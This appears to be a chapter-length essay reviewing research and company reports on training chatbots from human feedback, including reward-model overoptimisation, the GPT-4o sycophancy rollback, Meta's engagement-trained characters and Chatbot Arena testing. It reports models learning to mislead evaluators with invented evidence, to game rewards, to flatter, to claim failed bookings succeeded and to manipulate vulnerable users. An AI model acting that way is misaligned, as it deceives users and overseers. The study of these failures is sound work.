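| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these values, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

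If the noise in the reward model were independent and bell-shaped, part of every gain would be illusory, as in the tournament of research ideas, but the gold score would still rise. A decline means that the errors don't fit this description. For example, the reward model may overrate a particular kind of odd answer, which the generator produces more often as training goes on.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger generator gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty, meant to prevent this kind of damage, did not raise the gold score the generator could reach at a given divergence, and acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

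*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 when they optimised generators directly on comparisons, without a reward model. It is less clear how much further developers can safely train with more data, since Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons.

In this experiment the gold model was correct by definition, so the curve measures how badly a reward model can misrepresent its evaluators. It does not account for the evaluators' own mistakes.

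### More convincing, not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers so they could identify evaluators' mistakes. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per argument to judge whether the model's answer was correct, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

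For reading, the researchers tried training with two reward models based on human judgments. One learned from people who had judged, without a time limit, arguments about similar passages. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own requests. There were too few human judgments for programming, so the researchers based the reward on a simulated hurried evaluator that approved any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

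| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated evaluator | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were correct barely more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

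Before training, the reading model's made-up quotations were sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched sides halfway through. Afterwards, it could support a wrong answer with plausible invented statistics and a consistent argument. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own, which its incorrect programs could pass. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent, and its mistake was easier to find.

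Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models did get better at the tasks and misled people much less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

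The programming result is less surprising, because the researchers built its reward around the evaluators' habit of running two or three simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, since those votes came from ordinary users with ordinary requests. But both tasks put evaluators under time pressure. The passages ran to about 5,000 word fragments, more than most people can read in three minutes, so the reading task was partly a case of partial observability. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the study does not show how evaluators with an hour would have done.

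### Users who reward the wrong thing

The evaluators in that study were paid to find the truth. Users of a product have other aims and may give a thumbs up for being told what they want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated reactions of this kind. Language models wrote the users' messages and rated the users' satisfaction. The training method, KTO, uses individual thumbs up and thumbs down, so it doesn't need comparisons between responses, which most products don't collect.

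The chatbot started as a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training, and within a few rounds it learned harmful ways of pleasing the simulated users. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or steal. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The theory of Lang and colleagues describes a similar assistant that hides its installation errors, but here training produced the behaviour in a working chatbot.

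In one set of runs, only some users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Disapproval from the other 98 per cent did not prevent this, because a generator learns what to say in each context and their reactions affected how it answered users like them.

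Williams and colleagues made these users easy to recognise by having a language model write background details implying that such a user was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations would give fainter clues. The researchers also concede that one of their four settings, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find easily influenced users if they exist and can be recognised, but not how many there are.

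The results of trying to prevent this behavior should worry developers more. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, the chatbot did better on safety tests but behaved almost as badly with the simulated users. Having a language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

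Other research suggests that real people reward agreement less consistently than these simulated users did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of real people's choices: Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer for the AI company Anthropic; and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. In the researchers' checks, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92 per cent of the time.

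| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference for false moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. People preferred agreement on average, but often because the user was right. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was false, Chatbot Arena voters still strongly favoured agreement, whereas the Community Alignment participants slightly preferred answers that challenged it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say human feedback teaches flattery because people like to be flattered. The result depends largely on who judges, what they judge and what instructions they get.

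A weak preference for agreeable answers can still matter. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer won 52.5 per cent of the time, excluding ties. In the earlier flattery example, where training amplifies any trait that goes along with reward, a bias of the same size doubled the share of flattering outputs at β = 0.1. The small average preference is therefore reassuring only if the agreement being rewarded is mostly deserved.

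The same study tested whether an automated judge could add to the problem. The researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language model favour agreement. They wrote grading instructions that either stressed or played down each value, and trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. With randomly chosen values, it rose in some cases and fell in others.

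### How training narrows the output

People may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and blames it for the loss of variety that often follows RLHF or DPO. For example, a model asked repeatedly for a joke may keep telling the same one.

The exact solution of the penalised objective shows how a small bias could have this effect. Suppose evaluators' rewards have two parts, the quality of an output and a bonus for being typical, equal to a × log p(y). Here p(y) is the output's probability under the reference model and a is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution gives

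q(y) = p(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(quality(y)/β) / Z

Without the bias, a is zero, and equally good jokes keep their original probabilities. With the bias, training raises each probability to a power greater than one, which makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. In an example with three equally good jokes and a = 0.2, joke A beats joke B in 52.6 per cent of direct comparisons and joke C in 54.6 per cent.

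| Joke | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| B | 30% | 29% | 17% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 5% | 1% |

Evaluators barely notice the difference between the jokes, yet hard training nearly eliminates two of them. The bias could do this without overoptimisation, since the reward model in this calculation predicts the evaluators' choices perfectly. The calculation doesn't prove that typicality bias is the main cause in practice, because small differences in quality would be magnified in the same way and the bias may not follow a logarithm.

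Variety also matters in tasks other than writing jokes. *PRISM* (2026) describes research in which different models gave similar answers to open-ended requests. In mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer, models repeat the same solution patterns, so generating more attempts helps less than it would if the attempts varied more.

One remedy, called Verbalized Sampling, needs no further training. Users ask for several answers at once, each with its probability, and then draw one at random according to those probabilities. For example, they might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model that always gives the same joke when asked for one has to produce others to fill the list.

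It is less clear that the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers the model can think of, on questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. Part of the gap came from where the instructions were placed. The original prompt puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and a plain request placed there did slightly worse than Verbalized Sampling.

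These results concern lists of correct answers and might not hold for jokes or stories. But a model that can list most of the possible answers when prompted has evidently not lost them, and training has changed which one it gives first. *PRISM* also mentions methods that act during training, such as extra reward for rare outcomes or for answers that differ in meaning. These methods closely resemble the exploration bonuses that theorists have proposed.

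### Learning from complaints

The most encouraging results with real users come from a method that learns mainly from their complaints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *DRIFT* that only 1 to 3 per cent of chatbot users click feedback buttons, but many more show what they think in their next message, by correcting the chatbot or asking again. They used a public collection of about 89,000 conversations between real people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 had inferred from users' messages that they were dissatisfied in about 12 per cent of the conversations and satisfied in 5 per cent.

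1. They first trained a model on 491 cases in which a user had complained about one answer and been satisfied with the next.
2. For every other complaint, they kept the answer the user had disliked as the loser of a comparison.
3. The model read the conversation, including the complaint, and wrote a new answer. This became the winner, without anyone checking it.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then had the improved model write new winners and repeated the process.

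They compared this method with two others. SPIN treats answers that satisfied users as winners and the model's own answers as losers. Iterative DPO uses the current model to write both answers, but includes the complaint in the input only for the winner. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, after two rounds.

| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
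|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| The 491 first cases only | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 20.6 | 29.0 |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 41.2 | 40.1 |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 complaints | 51.1 | 43.8 | 41.5 |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 complaints | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 |

DRIFT clearly beat the alternatives on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and a larger model gained about as much as the smaller one. Over five rounds, the smaller model's WildBench score with DRIFT rose until the fourth and then levelled off, while its scores with the other two methods peaked after the first round and declined. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are less impressive. When they were adjusted for length, so that a model couldn't win by writing more, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 491 cases.

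The method also seems to preserve variety. Wang and colleagues drew 128 answers from each model for 50 requests, mapped them by meaning and marked the regions that a reward model scored highly. DRIFT's answers covered more of these regions than those of the other two methods. This is some evidence that learning from people doesn't have to lead to a single safe style, though the test used a reward model's scores to define good answers.

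It is still uncertain how much the complaints themselves contributed. In DRIFT's comparisons, the preferred answer always came from Qwen and the rejected one from ChatGPT, so the model may have gained partly from preferring its own style. A test that used ChatGPT answers users hadn't complained about as the rejected ones would separate the two explanations. Training on GPT-4's scores for a different set of answers, instead of on users' complaints, improved the WildBench results by roughly the same amount. Even so, reactions that users give for free were about as useful as labels that someone has to produce.

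Wang and colleagues report that DRIFT did not make the models more toxic or easier to misuse, but Williams and colleagues found that similar tests could miss manipulation. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to use real complaints, by Liu and colleagues in 2025, which had less success. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on rewritten answers, without using the disliked ones as negative examples. The model improved on short tasks but gained little on WildBench.

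### Which reactions to learn from

DRIFT discards most conversations because they contain no clear reaction. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how much such selection matters for a small model that learns every night from its own work. He simulated all the users. In most of the experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model did 30 shopping tasks a day for them in an imitation online store. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, most lasting two weeks and some a year.

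| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Average score after 14 days, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, judging its own work | 27 |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The model improved within a week and kept its gains when its work was judged against the true outcome. When it judged its own work, it learned almost as fast but then lost most of what it had learned. The five runs based on explicit verdicts used at most seven attempts each because clear praise was rare, but none of those attempts were failures. Three of the five runs scored between 54 and 61.

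Kongsilp then made the users more lifelike and had a separate program, which stayed fixed during the run, read their reactions. Some users now thanked the model warmly for trying and left without the shoes they wanted. The program mistook a few of these polite farewells for approval. In three of the five runs, the model learned from them on the first night and stopped completing any purchases, so its score collapsed to 3 or less.

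A later version of the program ignored any reaction in which the user gave no clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1 per cent of failures that received polite reactions for successes, compared with 16 per cent before. With this version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved by training on the true outcome. So a model can learn a good deal from ordinary reactions if they are carefully filtered. But by day 60 those four runs had declined to between 9 and 22, although very few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp does not know whether that caused the decline.

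Across 97 two-week runs, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp notes, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on the separate program, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below.

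The shopping task makes learning look easier than it usually is, because the model learned to complete a purchase, which is much simpler than learning good taste or how to give sound advice. It bought something in only 19 per cent of tests before training and in 99 per cent after training in which the true outcome set its score. Its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

Reading reactions carefully did not help when users could not see what had happened. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see the database where the model was supposed to make their changes, so they sincerely thanked it even after failures. The program read their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on these reactions, a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4 per cent of tasks, down from 23 per cent. Even training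 on verified successes lowered its overall score, to 13 per cent. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, which the model was already better at. It improved somewhat on these but became much worse at helping phone customers, who were not included in the training.

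## What happened when deployed products learned from users

Kongsilp could choose how his simulated users behaved, but companies with deployed chatbots have to learn from whoever uses them. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published accounts of how real users' reactions relate to what their chatbots do. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying data, and each company was describing its own product, so the failures they admit are more credible than the successes they claim.

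### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a more detailed account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

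OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic.

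An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose flattering answers score 0.2 points lower than other answers on the older signals combined, and 0.5 points higher on the thumbs signal. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores. Flattering answers make up 20 per cent of the reference model's output, and β is 0.1.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Reward gap in favour of flattery | Flattering share after training |
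|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 20% | −0.06 | 12% |
| 40% | +0.08 | 36% |

Suppose two changes each move 20 points of weight to the thumbs signal. A developer who tests either change alone will find less flattery than in the reference model. With both changes, the share of flattering answers nearly doubles from its starting level.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new model with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released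 the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. Its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, and the update had trained the model to earn a thumbs up. If the model had learned to get approval by flattering people, that would have appeared as an improvement in the test. Controlled studies by Cheng and colleagues also suggest this, since people in them rated a sycophantic model's answers more highly.

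OpenAI's two accounts establish that it added the thumbs signal, that its tests missed the problem and that it withdrew the model. OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. It "believes" that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The claim that thumbs-up clicks made ChatGPT sycophantic therefore goes further than OpenAI did.

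User feedback also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored it along with other signals in the two days after the release, but did not say which kind of feedback changed its mind. Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good. It had already said in its first account that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

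### Meta's chat characters

OpenAI treated users' approval as one goal among several. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built to increase engagement. People use it to create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1, made 15 versions, and deployed eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

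They tested each of these eight on randomly chosen users for a week, while a control group kept the existing model. They measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the week when a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all.

The main reward came from a preference model trained on the choices of hired annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The table's two middle columns show how often this model ranked the new version's replies above the previous version's.

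| Version | Preferred on users' messages | Preferred on internal testers' messages | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
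| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their detailed figures support only six, since version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. On each measure, five of the eight versions made gains too large to put down to chance. This is still strong evidence that a company can use people's judgments to make a product that its users return to. As engagement rose, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8.

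The results also support the theorists' argument for fresh feedback. A model trained on recent conversations had 10.6 per cent more depth than one trained on conversations with earlier versions. The preference model also went out of date quickly. A version trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61 per cent of annotators' choices in live chats from its latest batch, but only 50 to 51 per cent in the next three batches, no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored its accuracy.

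Version 12 was the failure. The preference model rated its replies to users' messages more highly than it had rated any earlier version's, but users overall did not engage more, and active users engaged less. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overoptimisation and decided that a new version should win no more than 65 per cent of the preference model's comparisons, and ideally 60 per cent.

Their results give little support for that limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on users' messages and were among the most successful. Version 12 is more unusual for its 27-point gap between scores on users' and testers' messages; no other version had a gap above 11 points. A large gap may be the better warning, but one failure in eight is too little evidence for a firm rule.

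### What users were reacting to

The team also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give it a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the models for these two signals largely rated the same versions as better as the preference model did. The two models' scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12, so this agreement evidently did not guard against the failure of version 12. Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because they had learned four biases from users' behaviour.

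Users often reward a useful reply only later in the conversation. A character may ask someone planning a trip a helpful question, such as which month they want to travel in. The user answers without clicking anything, then gives a thumbs up to the finished plan. The model that predicts thumbs then learns to score long, concrete replies above questions, even when a question makes the later answer good.

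Many users click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. They may be rating the whole conversation, but the click is recorded as a rating of the farewell, which often includes flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy, though neither of OpenAI's accounts of that sycophancy mentions the ends of conversations.

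The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the two receive equal numbers of reactions, and 90 per cent are positive for role-play but 50 per cent for images. A model could then give every role-play reply the same high score and every image the same low one. Given one liked and one disliked output picked at random, it would rank them correctly 74 per cent of the time, counting ties as half correct. The model would look useful even though it couldn't distinguish a better role-play reply from a worse one.

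Users' moods also carry over from earlier turns. Someone delighted by the last three replies may give a thumbs up to a mediocre fourth. The models learned to rely on how satisfied the user already seemed and gave too little weight to the reply they were supposed to score.

When a hired annotator compares two replies to the same message, the activity and history are the same for both replies, so these can't favor either one. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to isolated clicks. But comparisons don't help with delayed rewards, because the annotator still judges a clarifying question before anyone has seen the answer it leads to.

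The conversation so far can also affect the generator directly. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not be rewarded. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team explains that the generator imitates the style of earlier turns, so a habit can spread without being rewarded.

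Nie and colleagues kept the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation for a more limited purpose. A model writes several replies to each message, and the predicted scores help to choose the best one as an example for later training. The signals are only used to select among replies already written, so they cannot keep pulling the generator towards whatever scores highest. The researchers give the failure of version 12 as one reason for this caution, but they do not say they had trained version 12 directly on user signals.

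None of these tests shows whether the characters were good for the people who talked to them, because engagement was both the goal and the measure of success. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in theory that engagement can rise because people value something more or because they find it harder to stop.

### When users approve of losing control

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could weaken a user's own judgment, by leading them to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to the chatbot, or let it make a personal decision for them. In one pattern, people asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent the chatbot's words unchanged.

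Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall.

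Ratings fell only when users noticed that something had gone wrong. In conversations with signs that harm had already happened, users who had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgments often expressed regret and rated the conversations well below average. Some who had sent messages the chatbot drafted wrote "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings. This is partial observability in a real product, since people who have been misled usually don't know it when they rate the conversation.

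These ratings do not prove that users prefer to be disempowered. Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask a chatbot to make decisions about their relationships may also give higher ratings in general. But the pattern held in every subject area they examined, so a tendency to rate personal conversations higher than technical ones can't fully explain it.

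They also checked whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude had the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial requests that invited disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude and had the preference model choose among them. The share of disempowering answers it chose changed little as the number of options increased. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but it did not correct the problem. The program that graded the answers was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

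### Public votes between chatbots

A developer can learn from users without training on their votes, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one users like best. Chatbot Arena, the public voting website, lets developers test versions this way before a release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of its comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. If a developer publishes only the best score, that score reflects luck as well as quality.

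The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation but give two different figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. On the usual chess-style scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of comparisons. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes, and said this disappears as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, adds that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions.

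Singh and colleagues also tested the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly one time in four. The test is therefore no evidence that the site treats identical models differently, but it shows that luck can move a model past several competitors.

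Collecting new votes on a chosen model removes the luck from its score, but not the effect of choosing it for its appeal to Chatbot Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The two versions' scores differed by 38 points, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the winner is also better for other people and other tasks, but votes alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

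Another experiment gives some reason for doubt. When Singh and colleagues took 70 per cent of a model's training examples from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena-Hard's requests resemble those on Chatbot Arena, but LMArena points out that there are only 500 of them and that a language model judges the answers. The experiment shows that a model can specialise in this kind of request, but doesn't measure how many more human votes it would win.

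Fairness is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, a company that competes on the site, say that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions privately. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test this way. It has promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. Simon Willison complained on his blog that LMArena's first response avoided the main issue, that developers could hide their lower scores. Those scores would show how often attempts to please voters fail.

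### What the records leave out

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news, have learned from clicks for much longer than chatbots have. *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims, 2018) studied how the design of the screen affects what such a system can learn. The researchers asked 578 people to choose a film to watch from a set of 1,155, then to choose again from a different set of the same size. Some people saw only posters, while others also saw each film's year, genre and rating. Some could read more about a film by moving the mouse over it, while others had to click. The researchers counted opening a description and the time spent reading it as signs of interest. To check what those signs meant, they asked people at the end how much they wanted to see some of the films.

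Schnabel and colleagues found that these design choices could improve the feedback while keeping the system pleasant to use. A record of clicks therefore reflects the design of the screen as well as the viewer's taste. If clicking takes more effort than moving the mouse, equally interested viewers will give less feedback by clicking, and they can give none on films that never appear on the screen. Someone who looks at 100 of the 1,155 films and picks one gives the system no reaction to the other 91 per cent, which may include a film they would have liked much more.

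An A/B test has the same limitation. OpenAI could compare users' reactions to the old and new versions of GPT-4o, but not to a third version it had not built. Meta's gains likewise show that its characters became more engaging than earlier ones, but not how much more engaging another kind of character might have been.

The people who react are also not typical of a product's users. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, and 600 dislike it. If one in 100 of those who dislike it clicks thumbs down, and one in 20 of the others clicks thumbs up, the developer sees 6 negative votes and 20 positive ones. The answer gets 77 per cent approval although most people disliked it. More users would reduce the random error in this figure but would not remove the bias.

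The mix of people who react can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with a risk of disempowerment rose during 2025, but they could not tell why. They suggest, among other explanations, that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people vote to complain about them. If 900 of 1,000 votes concern simple mistakes and half of those disappear, all other votes rise from 10 to 18 per cent of the total, even if nothing else has changed.

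Meta avoided part of this problem by measuring what all users in each group did. But depth covers only active users, so it can rise when the least interested ones leave. If ten people send ten messages each and ten send two, the average is six. If five of those who send two leave, the average rises to 7.3, although nobody is sending more. Breadth would normally fall in that case, but it rose in the versions with the largest gains in depth, so users leaving is unlikely to explain those gains.

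Written comments are more informative than clicks, but the people who write them are self-selected too. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people found the flattery irritating, and a few tested for it by proposing bad business ideas to see if the chatbot would object. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted an affirming response. A single approval rate would hide this disagreement. Because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, they cannot tell how common either attitude is among ChatGPT's users.

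Even an accurate record of everyone's reactions may not show what caused them, because companies often change several things at once. Meta let its characters produce images on request in version 9 and offer them unprompted in version 10. Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7 per cent gain in breadth to the first feature and a 2.1 per cent gain to the second, alongside other improvements. These gains equal the two versions' total gains, so they are little evidence of what the model learned from people's reactions. The team isolated some other causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, one model had 1.5 per cent more breadth than another that differed only in the formula used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have retrained the April update without the thumbs signal and compared the two models for sycophancy, but neither of its accounts reports such a test.

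## Trials of changing what evaluators are shown

A thumbs up under a chatbot's answer is a reaction to that answer alone, and the records from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic suggest that it can leave out a lot. Researchers have tried to get better reactions by changing what they show people. In their trials, evaluators learned what an answer had led to, read a list of its flaws, judged behaviour that a system had not yet tried, or chose from a wider range of ideas.

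### Showing the consequences

Shoppers who ask a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution cannot fully judge its advice until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that collecting ratings before then rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. Waiting for the real consequences takes time, and some are too harmful to inflict on people for a rating, so the researchers simulate the consequences instead. Their method targets qualities that people cannot judge from the output alone.

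1. A real or simulated shopper asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper cannot.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model, acting as a "world model", simulates what happens next. For example, the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and its outcome compares them with another conversation and its outcome.
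5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way, with a reward model or with DPO.

As in the model of Lang and colleagues, an immediate rating reflects the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the evaluator believes each one is. The chatbot can raise this average by convincing people that a product has features it lacks. A rating in hindsight uses the world model's probabilities instead. The chatbot cannot change these probabilities with such claims, because the developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

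Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1, and a particular set has a 10 per cent chance of being suitable. If the chatbot persuades the shopper that the chance is 90 per cent, the shopper will value the purchase at 0.8 at the end of the conversation. With hindsight, its average value is −0.8.

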